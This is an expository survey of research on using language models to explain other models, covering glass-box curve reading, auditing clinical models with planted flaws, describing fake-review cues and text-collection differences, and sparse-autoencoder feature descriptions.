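Some models are simple enough that an explainer can read the model itself. In a generalized additive model, each variable has its own curve, and the model adds up the heights of the curves:

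g(E[Y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

For a yes-or-no outcome, E[Y] is the predicted probability, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve learned from the data. The function g converts the probability into log-odds, the same total that logistic regression computes. Mumuni and Mumuni describe this as a linear model in which functions replace the constant weights. For example, the curve for age might add 0.9 to the total for every patient aged 85 and subtract 0.8 for every patient aged 40, whatever their test results. In a model with interactions, by contrast, two patients of the same age can have different SHAP values for age.

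An explainable boosting machine is a widely used model of this kind. *Using Interpretable Machine Learning to Predict Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2022) describes its training procedure, which fits a very small decision tree to one variable, then another to the next, and cycles through all the variables many times. Each tree corrects a little of the remaining error. The sum of all the trees for one variable is that variable's curve, which rises and falls in steps. The procedure can also add terms for important pairs of variables.

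Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) proposed having a language model read such curves in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*. The language model looks for anomalies that contradict prior knowledge, suggests reasons for them, and proposes changes to the glass-box model that would remove them. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkToEBM, their open-source software for this purpose. TalkToEBM writes each curve as text, listing the curve's value in each interval of the variable. The language model first describes the curve's general shape and then answers more specific questions, such as whether anything about it is surprising. In response to a final prompt, it combines the summaries of all the curves.

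The curves had to be worked through separately at the time because a model of the pneumonia records took up 43,592 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), and GPT-4 could take in only about 32,000. No single curve took up more than 2,345 tokens.

Bordt and colleagues first checked whether GPT-4 could read a curve. It read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognized 11 of the 12 curves that only rise or only fall, but it also put 9 of the 50 other curves in that category. Most of those 9 came very close to only rising or only falling. The older GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the 75 values correctly.

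The researchers then asked GPT-4 to find surprises in the pneumonia model's curve for creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. GPT-4 noted that the predicted risk of death fell once creatinine passed about 5, and fell again after about 10.4, although high levels usually indicate worse health. It suggested that the model might have learned an inaccurate pattern from a handful of patients, or that patients with extreme levels received more intensive care, and it mentioned the wide margins of error. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful.

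If the drop comes from too few patients, one should smooth it out, but if it comes from better treatment, it may be real and dangerous to act on. The drop could also arise because the model includes blood urea nitrogen, another indicator of kidney trouble. When two variables carry similar information, training can put most of the effect in one curve and a compensating effect in the other. An explainer given only the creatinine curve can't detect this, so it also needs the curves for related variables.

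### Reading the curve or recalling the facts

GPT-4 had learned about kidneys and pneumonia in training, before it was shown any curve. It could have produced a sensible account of most medical models from that knowledge alone, but the account would be wrong where a medical model had learned something unusual.

Bordt and colleagues tested for this by altering the curves. A model of survival on the *Titanic* predicted that women were more likely to survive. GPT-4 described this correctly and mentioned the rule of "women and children first". When the researchers swapped the values for men and women, GPT-4 reported that being male raised the chance of survival and called the finding counterintuitive. They also turned all the curves upside down in a model that identifies a species of iris, and GPT-4's description changed to match, even though the iris dataset was in its training data.

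In both cases the direction in the description came from the curve. The evacuation rule must have come from memory, because the curve contains only numbers. A single description can therefore combine information from the curve with recalled facts, so each part needs a separate test. Bordt and colleagues call their evidence "far from conclusive" because it consists of a few examples.

Flipping the curve could also test an explainer's reasons. If the explainer gives equally confident medical reasons for the real creatinine curve and an upside-down copy, its confidence is no evidence that its reason for the real curve is right.

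Another safeguard is to use data that the explainer can't have seen, but this can be hard to arrange. Although the pneumonia records have never been public, many papers discuss the asthma pattern, so an explainer could recall it without reading anything.

One can also hide the variables' names. In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) called the variables A, B, C and so on, so GPT-4 could not rely on what it knew about income or criminal records. For each prediction, they made small random changes to the input and ran the model being explained on each changed input. GPT-4 saw 16 of these inputs with the model's outputs and had to name the most important variables.

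The researchers compared GPT-4's answers with the true weights of logistic regression models, using a score from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement) for the top three variables. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.88 on data about blood donors, where random guessing scored 0.50, and 0.76 on data about defendants released on bail, where guessing scored 0.31. LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around each input, scored 1.00 on both. GPT-4 did better than SHAP, but the comparison is unfair to SHAP because a SHAP value depends on both the variable's weight and how far a person's value is from the average, so it may rank variables differently from the weights.

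With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 almost never identified the top variable in the bail data, apparently because several variables were about equally important and it listed them alphabetically. Giving it more than 16 examples made its answers worse. In the same study, GPT-4 picked out important words in product and film reviews nearly as well as LIME. The prompt showed the actual words, so GPT-4 could have relied partly on knowing which ones sound positive or negative.

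If variables are given only labels like "variable C", a language model can't tell whether a pattern is surprising or suggest a reason for it. Both tasks require it to compare the pattern with what is normal for those variables, which it can't recall without their names.

### What newer models find by asking questions

All of these results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024 that are far weaker than those of 2026. Kroeger and colleagues chose the examples for GPT-4, whereas newer systems can choose which inputs to try. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) tested language models on artificial systems such as small programs and equations. The models often proposed hypotheses that were too complicated or didn't account for some of the evidence. Choosing their own inputs helped, especially when they had been missing evidence.

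In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a much larger test on medical data. They trained eight models on records of 11,707 stroke patients, using logistic regression, explainable boosting machines, another tree-based method and neural networks. They then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed a known risk factor, and some had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra could query the models with made-up patients but had no access to their internals. It examined each of the 32 models three times.

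The explainer found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It could see the variables' names, but it couldn't have learned a reversed effect of age from medical textbooks, so this is strong evidence that it was reading the models. It missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversals, in all three attempts. However, the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

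GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. On average, the formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' predicted log-odds. But half of the formulas had 128 terms or more, which made them hardly intelligible.

The lists of problems were less reliable. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of these were real but smaller than the test required, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. When the explainer found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first. But it also reported problems in 21 of 24 examinations of models without planted flaws, and in 11 of those the problem listed first was not found in the model.

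Liu and Yang also asked for relationships that a medical reader would not expect, and tested 601 of them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. The explained models had learned a good deal of noise along with the real patterns, so accurate explanations of them included that noise. Checking the relationships against the training data beforehand raised the share to 33%, about the same as the 30% for candidates from an ordinary statistical search. GPT-6 Astra's own estimates of which relationships would hold up were only slightly better than chance.

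## Explaining predictive words by how people use them

A column such as "age" measures the same thing for every patient in a table, but writers choose words for many reasons. A classifier that only counts words has no record of those reasons. Qu and colleagues used hotel reviews to test whether language models can supply them.

### From thirty words to nine descriptions

The researchers used the same 1,600 Chicago reviews as Lai and colleagues, and another 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, half of them fake.

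The model to be explained was a logistic regression classifier with one feature per word. A word's value for a review rises with how often the review uses it and falls with how many other reviews contain it. Qu and colleagues divided the Chicago reviews into ten parts and trained the classifier ten times, each time holding back a different part for testing. The average F1 score was 0.88. From each of the ten classifiers, they took the 25 words that most strongly indicated a genuine review and the 25 that most strongly indicated a fake one. They kept only the words selected all ten times, which left 16 for genuine reviews and 14 for fake ones. Any two of the classifiers shared eight ninths of their training reviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among classifiers trained on ten separate collections would be.

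Unlike the Amazon study, this one did not measure whether people find each word odd. The researchers simply expected most readers to wonder about the words.

The prompt described the explainer as an expert in detecting deception, listed all 30 words, and asked for patterns of language or psychology that are related to the words and appear in genuine and fake reviews. The explainer received no reviews. Four models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Nova Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did the task, and the researchers combined their answers into nine descriptions, which the table paraphrases. The published word list leaves out one of the 16 words for genuine reviews.

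| Words | Sign of | Description |
|---|---|---|
| location, street, river, Michigan | Genuine | The writer gives concrete locations and landmarks |
| rate, priceline | Genuine | The writer mentions prices, booking sites or value for money |
| reviews, helpful, us | Genuine | The writer refers to other reviews or wants to help readers |
| small, large, quiet, bathroom, floor, breakfast | Genuine | The writer describes specific features that others could check |
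| luxury, luxurious | Fake | The writer overstates luxury and service |
| hotel, Chicago, millennium | Fake | The writer uses generic terms and prominent names of places or brands |
| seemed, recently, definitely | Fake | The writer sounds certain or is vague about time |
| food, towels | Fake | The writer lists amenities without details |
| husband, vacation, staying, experience | Fake | The writer uses family roles or a staged story to sound believable |

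The description for "Chicago" is hard to apply. A reader could count Michigan Avenue, one of the city's best-known streets, as a concrete landmark, which suggests a genuine review, or as a prominent place name, which suggests a fake. The explainer also had to guess what some words referred to. "Millennium" could be part of a hotel's name or refer to Chicago's Millennium Park, and there is no way to tell which from a list of words.

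Qu and colleagues suggest something more specific, that fake reviews give the hotel's full name. One could test this by counting how often "Chicago" is part of a hotel's name in fake and in genuine reviews.

### Testing the descriptions on reviews

Qu and colleagues had each language model classify all 1,600 Chicago reviews, once without help and once with the descriptions in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Fakes found without | Fakes found with |
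|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 67.8% | 36.1% | 44.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 69.6% | 48.4% | 58.4% |
| Nova Pro | 55.1% | 59.6% | 19.4% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 66.0% | 36.3% | 42.4% |

Three of the four unaided models were right about 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers regard the unaided models as no better than random guessing because their F1 scores averaged only 0.48, which is too harsh. The F1 scores were low because the models labeled so few reviews fake, so any advice that led the models to label more reviews fake might have raised their scores.

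Another comparison makes that explanation less likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote descriptions using only its general knowledge of how liars write, and others from a random sample of 30 genuine and 30 fake reviews. Its accuracy was 66.9% without help, but fell to 59.9% with the general-knowledge descriptions and 62.7% with those from the sample reviews. With the general-knowledge descriptions, it caught 434 of the 800 fakes instead of 387, but it also labeled 276 genuine reviews as fake instead of 117. The effect of the descriptions therefore depended on what they said.

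The words came from the same reviews that the models then classified, so this was not a test on held-out data. The test also evaluated all the descriptions together, so if the one about "Chicago" were wrong, the others could still have produced the gain. The best F1 score with descriptions was 0.66, far below the classifier's 0.88, so the descriptions convey only part of what the classifier learned.

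For a test on new data, Qu and colleagues turned the descriptions into features. They instructed Gemma-7B, a language model whose word probabilities researchers can read, to write a hotel review that fits a description *p*. They then computed how probable each real review *r* would be as its response:

P(r | p) = P(w₁ | p) × P(w₂ | p, w₁) × … × P(w_n | p, w₁, …, w_{n−1})

Here w₁ to w_n are the words of the review. A review full of place names should be more probable after an instruction to use prominent place names. The researchers trained three classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on the 480 reviews from the other cities.

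| Features | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Descriptions | 71.7% | 0.75 |
| Both | 77.9% | 0.75 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the descriptions carry over to other cities better than the words do. The descriptions alone had a higher F1 than the words but slightly lower accuracy. Adding the descriptions to the words gave a clearer improvement, with 19 more reviews classified correctly. Some of this gain may have another source, because the probability of a whole review also depends on its length and on how ordinary its wording is, and either could help to identify fakes. Repeating the test with nine irrelevant descriptions would show how much of the gain comes from the descriptions' content.

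The descriptions seem to help people too. In an online study with 220 participants, those who received the descriptions were significantly better at spotting fakes on their own than those who saw only the predictive words. In interviews with eight other people, all said that highlighted words alone confused them. Most of them accepted the descriptions that agreed with their own rules of thumb and rejected the rest, so they might reject a correct description of an unintuitive pattern.

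Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single subject, prompted each explainer only once without revising its answers, and relied mainly on laypeople as judges. They also warn that people could use the descriptions to write more convincing fakes.

### A description can fit the data and not the classifier

All of these tests used the true labels, "genuine" and "fake", not the classifier's own outputs. The descriptions are therefore claims about how people write and may not be faithful to the classifier, as Qu and colleagues note.

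An explanation can be true of the data without describing what the classifier learned. When the researchers trained a classifier on reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles, city names were again among the strongest signs of a fake, so "fake reviews name the city" is true of the data in all four cities. But the classifier trained on Chicago reviews has no feature for naming the city. It has a weight for the word "Chicago", which doesn't help it detect a fake review that praises a hotel in Houston.

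Suppose someone replaces "Houston" with "Chicago" in that Houston review. The review now names the wrong city, so the description gives no reason to be more suspicious of it, but the classifier would rate it more likely to be fake. A faithful description would be "The classifier treats the word 'Chicago' as a sign of a fake, wherever the hotel is." That would help someone predict the classifier's mistakes in a new city, but not spot a fake there.

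### Proposing differences and checking each one

Other researchers compare two collections of text directly, without starting from a classifier's words, and test each description separately. The basic procedure comes from Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. One language model proposes differences and another checks them:

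1. GPT-3 receives five texts from each group and completes a sentence about how group 1 differs from group 0. Repeating this with other texts gives 60 proposals.
2. The researchers draw 400 random pairs, each with one text from each group. For every pair and proposal, a second model answers whether the text from group 1 fits the proposal better. It then answers again with the two texts swapped.
3. The researchers rank the proposals by how well these answers separate the groups and keep the best five.

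The score for one pair is

½ [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1]

where *s* is the proposal, x₁ and x₀ are the texts from groups 1 and 0, and V is 1 if the checker answers "yes" to the question whether the first text fits *s* better. The score is 1 if the checker prefers the text from group 1 both times and 0 if it prefers the other text both times. If it gives the same answer in both orders, the score is ½, so a checker that always answers "yes" gains nothing.

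Suppose that 60% of fake reviews and 40% of genuine ones name the city. In 36% of pairs, only the fake review names it, and the pair scores 1. In 16%, only the genuine review does, and the pair scores 0. The remaining 48% are ties and score ½. The average is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a worthless proposal, so the description is true but separates the groups poorly.

Zhong and colleagues tried the method on 54 collections for which people had already described the difference. They counted a success if one of the top five descriptions had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human one. A smaller version of GPT-3 without a checker succeeded on 4 collections. Adding the checker raised this to 17, training GPT-3 for the task raised it to 33, and using the largest GPT-3 raised it to 41, or 76%.

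Some of the method's descriptions were better than the human ones. Researchers had long used one collection of sentences to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The method described the "objective" group as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" group as quotes from film reviews, which is how the creators had assembled the collection.

These descriptions are also about the texts, but the same work includes an example of testing whether a classifier relies on a pattern found in them. In a collection of text messages, the method found that spam contains more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then took a classifier trained on that collection and gave it ten of their own research messages that contained links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them once the links were removed. This is a counterfactual test of the classifier, though on only a few messages,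 and the descriptions of hotel reviews still lack one.

### Adding a goal and combining descriptions

Two collections usually differ in many ways, and most of them are of no interest. For example, essays with high marks differ from essays with low marks in that they have higher marks. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore let the user state a goal, such as learning how the writing style differs. They also split each collection in half. The language models work with one half, and people judge the resulting descriptions on the other. The measure is the *validity* of a description *h*:

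V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over texts in A) − (average of T(h, x) over texts in B)

T(h, x) is how certain a judge is, from 0 to 1, that *h* is true of the text *x*. If 60% of fake reviews and 40% of genuine ones clearly name the city, the validity of "names the city" is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The researchers built 300 artificial pairs of collections. The collections in each pair differed in two known ways, only one of them relevant to the goal. GPT-4 found the relevant difference in 27% of cases when it had both the goal and a checker, 15% with only the checker, and 8% with only the goal. Removing the checker therefore lowered the success rate more than removing the goal did. Even with both, the method failed most of the time, though newer models may well do better.

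The full method also produced 3,296 descriptions for real collections. Paying people to judge them all would have cost too much, so Zhong and colleagues selected 21 promising ones, and human judgements supported 13 of these. The checker's estimates ranked the descriptions in roughly the same order as human judgements did, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but they tended to be too high. For reviews of two related airlines, the checker estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common for the cheaper one, while human judgements gave a difference of 16 points. Some of this discrepancy may arise because the checker worked with the same half of the texts that was used to generate the descriptions. Its scores are more reliable for ranking descriptions than for measuring how large a difference is.

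Even a valid description can mislead. Women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did. This could mean that family plays a larger part in women's happiness, but Zhong and colleagues point out that women might mention all kinds of people more often.

Checking descriptions one at a time can also select redundant ones. "Names the city" and "gives the hotel's full name" would both score well on fake reviews, even if they pick out the same reviews. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method that chooses descriptions that work well together. A language model labels whether each description fits each text, and a logistic regression classifier uses these labels to learn a weight for each description.

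Finding the set of descriptions is difficult because one cannot adjust a sentence slightly to reduce the error, as training does with a weight. Zhong and colleagues therefore represent each text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and find a direction in the space of these lists that helps the classifier. A language model receives texts sorted by how far they lie in that direction and proposes descriptions of what increases from the first text to the last. The method keeps the proposal that works best in the classifier, then repeatedly replaces the least useful description in the set.

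The researchers tested this on news articles in 20 classes, each defined by a topic, a place and a language. They measured how well the descriptions picked out the same articles as the true definitions. The average F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.51 when a language model simply proposed descriptions after reading some of the articles.

A classifier built this way needs no separate explanation of its features, because the descriptions are the features. However, it is a new classifier, so reading it does not reveal what an older one learned. Its features also depend on how the language model interprets each sentence, which may differ from how a reader would. For example, the model might count "near the Loop" as naming the city when a reader would not.

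### Searching for a sentence that works as an instruction

Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, define a good description differently. Their method looks for the sentence that, when added to a prompt, best enables a fixed language model to produce the right outputs. Given pairs such as "2 5 → 7" and "3 1 → 4", it should find something like "Add the inputs". Formally, it searches for

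ŝ = argmax_s Σ_i f(s, x_i, y_i)

where x_i is an input, y_i is the correct output, and f is the log-probability that the fixed model assigns to a text combining both with the sentence *s*. Only fluent sentences count.

The method cannot try every sentence, so it improves a few at a time. A language model receives examples from the data and suggests candidates, such as "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order". The method scores each candidate with the formula and keeps the best. It then cuts each of these off at a random point and has the model write a new ending. For example, it might shorten "Sum in order" to "Sum", which the model might then extend to "Sum the numbers". The process repeats until the scores stop improving.

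With GPT-J, a small model from 2021, the top sentence contained a correct keyword for 60% of arithmetic tasks and for 28% and 37% of tasks in two collections of language exercises. An older method that changes one word at a time reached 13%, 8% and 7%, and mostly produced strings of unrelated words.

In the work on text collections, the checker tests whether a claim is true of a text. *iPrompt* instead judges a sentence only by how well it helps a fixed model answer correctly, so it can select a question or instruction that makes no claim. For a task that separates vegetarian foods from others, it found "Are you a vegetarian?" For film reviews, "To summarize this review!" led GPT-3 to more correct answers than any comparable human-written prompt, but it does not describe how positive reviews differ from negative ones. For hotel reviews, the best-scoring prompt might be "Is this review fake?",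 which would rely on what the fixed model had already learned about fakes and would not explain why "Chicago" is predictive.

Conversely, a true description can lose because the fixed model cannot use it. On one of the collections of language exercises, GPT-J was right only 9% of the time even with the correct instruction. Singh and colleagues found that the method recovers a description well only if the model can do the task. The first test of the hotel descriptions also judged them by how well a language model classified with their help, so an accurate description could have failed if the model could not apply it.

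*iPrompt* describes how outputs relate to inputs, so it describes the data when given the true labels and a classifier's behaviour when given the classifier's outputs. Comparing two groups of text can also describe either one, since one can group reviews by the classifier's answer instead of by who wrote them. If the classifier is right most of the time, both ways of grouping give nearly the same groups, so the reviews it gets wrong are the most informative. A description that fits the outputs may still name something that only occurs alongside the real cause, and finding out requires a test like the one with hyperlinks.

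### Describing how two models differ

Two models can be about equally accurate and still disagree about many cases. Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025), in *VERBA*, use a language model to describe such disagreements. Using tables about blood donors, diabetes patients and cars, they made pairs of models whose accuracy differed by at most five percentage points but whose outputs differed for 15% to 30% of cases. They gave the language model a sample of cases with both models' outputs and asked it to state the ranges of each variable in which the two models disagree and what each one predicts there.

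Doda and colleagues tested each description by giving it to a second language model, along with new cases and the outputs of one model in the pair, and asking it to predict the outputs of the other. They report up to 80% overall accuracy for pairs that disagree on 20% to 25% of cases. This is at most a small improvement over copying the outputs it was given, which would be right 75% to 80% of the time.

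The separate scores for agreement and disagreement are more informative. For logistic regression models of blood donation, descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash led to correct predictions in 64% of cases where the models disagreed and 83% where they agreed. Copying the other model's prediction would score 0% and 100%. The descriptions therefore contained information about the disagreements, but using them instead of copying introduced about as many errors as it removed.

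Descriptions improved when the explainer also received the models' structure, mainly for decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, so each branch is already close to a sentence. For trees predicting blood donation, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 77% to 88%, clearly better than copying. The weights of logistic regression and neural networks helped much less, perhaps because an explainer has to do arithmetic to see what they imply for a particular donor.

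In another experiment, Doda and colleagues trained one model on the original donor records and another on a copy where they reversed the sign of a quarter of the values for time since the last donation. When the two logistic regression models disagreed, descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet led to correct predictions 88% of the time. This suggests that someone could study an unintuitive pattern by training one pneumonia model with asthma as a feature and one without it, then having an explainer describe the patients for whom their predictions differ.

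The published excerpts show why such descriptions need checking against the models. For one pair of logistic regression models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o singled out nearly the same range of donors. In Claude's description, the first model predicts that these people will donate and the second predicts that they won't. GPT-4o's description reverses these predictions. Both descriptions also give the time since the last donation as between about −90 and −60, apparently because the researchers had rescaled the data, so a reader could not tell which donors they meant. Running both models on a few donors in that range would show which description is right.

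## Describing features hidden inside a network

The features in the previous sections came with names, such as the column "age" or the word "Chicago", but the numbers inside a neural network don't. The network turns a text into a series of long lists of numbers, and many of those numbers are the outputs of small units called neurons. Before an explainer can describe a pattern in the network, a researcher has to find something in these numbers that a sentence could describe.

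### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A single neuron is the most obvious part of a network to describe, but the texts it responds to most strongly often seem to have nothing in common. Researchers find these texts by measuring the neuron's *activation*, a number for how strongly it responds to a given input. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, explain the lack of a common theme by *superposition*. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*.

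A network with two neurons might represent three concepts, with legal language producing the activations (1, 0), cooking (0, 1) and French (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron would then respond to both legal language and French, which are unrelated. But each concept still has its own direction in the network's activity, and these directions are better candidates for description than the neurons are.

Finding the directions is hard because the same numbers can fit different combinations of concepts. A text that produces (0.6, 0.8) may be in French, or it may contain some legal language and some cooking. Most texts contain only a few of all possible concepts, so French alone is the better guess.

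### How a sparse autoencoder separates the concepts

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into an intermediate list of numbers. In a *sparse autoencoder*, this list is usually much longer than the input, but nearly all of its entries are zero for any one input. A common form is

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activity at one place in the explained model, z is the list of new features, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activity, and z gives the amount of each direction to add. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimize

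L = Σ_j (x_j − x̂_j)² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity condition, which adds λ times the activation of each active feature. In the example with two neurons, "French" at strength 1 reconstructs the activity exactly and adds λ. Legal language at 0.6 plus cooking at 0.8 also reconstructs it exactly but adds 1.4λ, so training favours "French". *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) also describes a version that drops the second sum and instead keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

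Researchers hope that rarely active features will match concepts that people recognize, though nothing in this objective requires them to. Early work did find features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. But Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that the usual way of describing features assumes that every feature has a recognizable meaning. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so a description of the features can miss whatever the autoencoder left out.

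### From example texts to a sentence

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard way of writing these descriptions. They showed GPT-4 texts that strongly activated a neuron in the much older GPT-2 XL and asked it what the neuron responded to. They did this for all 307,200 neurons, but most of the descriptions were poor. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for how well they predicted their neurons' activations.

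Other researchers soon applied the procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B to describe features of two smaller models. They also simplified the test, asking only whether a feature would be active on a text, not how strongly.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, follow a recent version of the procedure:

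1. Run the explained model on a large collection of texts and record the feature's highest activation in each.
2. Sort the texts into bands by activation, with a separate band for texts in which the feature is inactive.
3. Draw ten texts from across the bands, cut each to a short snippet around its most active word, and mark every word whose activation exceeds 10% of the feature's maximum.
4. Show the grouped snippets to the explainer and ask for a description of at most 20 words.

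The middle bands keep the description from being too narrow. A feature might respond strongly to "refund" and more weakly to "discount" and "invoice". An explainer given only the strongest examples might write "the word refund", but the weaker ones show that the feature responds to payments in general. The inactive texts keep the description from being too broad. If they include complaints about broken products, the explainer can rule out "customer complaints".

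This works only if the collection contains the right contrasting examples. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello", the explainer will probably write "the name Tom", and that description will pass a test on the same collection. In an informal check, they had language models turn some descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the true activations. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

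### Odd features in a detector of machine-written text

Dugan and colleagues applied the procedure to a classifier that had learned patterns few people would guess. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to tell human peer reviews of machine-learning papers from reviews by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. They then trained sparse autoencoders on its activity at four layers, described the resulting features, and trained a logistic regression classifier on the features whose descriptions predicted their activations well. The table paraphrases the descriptions of four of the most influential features and gives the number of reviews containing each one.

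| Description | Sign of | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion about a paper | Human | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| A closing parenthesis followed by a full stop or similar mark | Human | 45,779 | 30 |

A reader can apply these descriptions to a new review, but they say only what the feature responds to. They don't explain why language models would so rarely end a sentence with a parenthesis, just as highlighting "Chicago" doesn't explain why that word matters. The reason could be a habit of the models or a side effect of how the reviews were collected and formatted. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the dataset contains clues left by collection or formatting, because every classifier they trained on it was nearly perfect. The person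 auditing the detector still has to decide which features it may use.

The researchers also tested the descriptions with counterfactuals, using a language model to rewrite documents with one described feature removed at a time. They then compared the change in the classifier's output with the feature's calculated importance. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for a more varied collection. The rewrites also altered features that were meant to stay the same. These side effects were larger relative to the intended change in the varied collection, which may explain part of the gap in correlation.

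### What a feature does to the output

The standard procedure looks for the inputs that activate a feature and ignores how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this can miss. One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but when the researchers amplify it, the model writes about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the inputs would expect amplification to produce more text about business.

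Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe the effect on outputs. VocabProj, the cheaper one, needs no example texts. It computes

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

where v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final activity into a score for every token. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores in w and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange intervenes directly. It runs the model on 32 random prompts, first normally and then with the feature fixed at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

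The researchers tested descriptions of features from four models in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written while the researchers amplified the feature and two written while they amplified other features, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

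Descriptions based on activating inputs did better on the input test, and descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. The gap on the input test was smaller for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where 85.6% of input-based descriptions passed, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange, both output-based methods. A worthless description would pass about half the time. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence generally produced the best results on both tests. Output-based descriptions also helped to find inputs that activated some "dead" features, which no known text had activated before.

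Liu and Deng describe features without an explainer. They compare a feature's weights with the model's internal representation of each token, once to find the tokens the feature recognizes and once to find those it promotes. One feature of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". In tests on two models, they paired features that had such a coherent group of tokens with comparable features that did not. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the feature with a coherent group changed the score of its top token more than removing the other feature did.

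Only about a quarter of the Gemma 2 features passed Liu and Deng's test for a coherent group of promoted tokens. The rest are not necessarily meaningless, because the share depends heavily on the test's three thresholds, each of which was set at the midpoint of one layer. One of the three measures also requires the top tokens to be spelled alike, which counts against a feature that promotes the names of many different cities. A more informative result is that in Llama 3.1 8B, the features with coherent tokens mostly recognize inputs in the early layers and promote outputs in the late ones. An explainer that sees only a feature's inputs or only its outputs will therefore do worse at some depths than at others.

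These methods matter most when the model being explained writes text. If it only labels reviews as genuine or fake, its features can do little more than push the answer toward one label or the other, and a weight like those in Dugan and colleagues' detector already gives the direction and strength of that push.

### Agents that test and revise their descriptions

In the standard procedure, the explainer writes its sentence after seeing the evidence once. Newer systems let it run experiments on the explained model and correct itself. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one such system, InterpAgent. For each candidate description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs the model on all of them, ranks the candidates by seven measures, and revises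 the description where it did badly.

The first description of one feature was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Tests showed that the feature responded to informal French, which the explainer had overlooked because the French examples were about technical problems. For another feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" did about equally well, so InterpAgent reported that the feature had more than one meaning.

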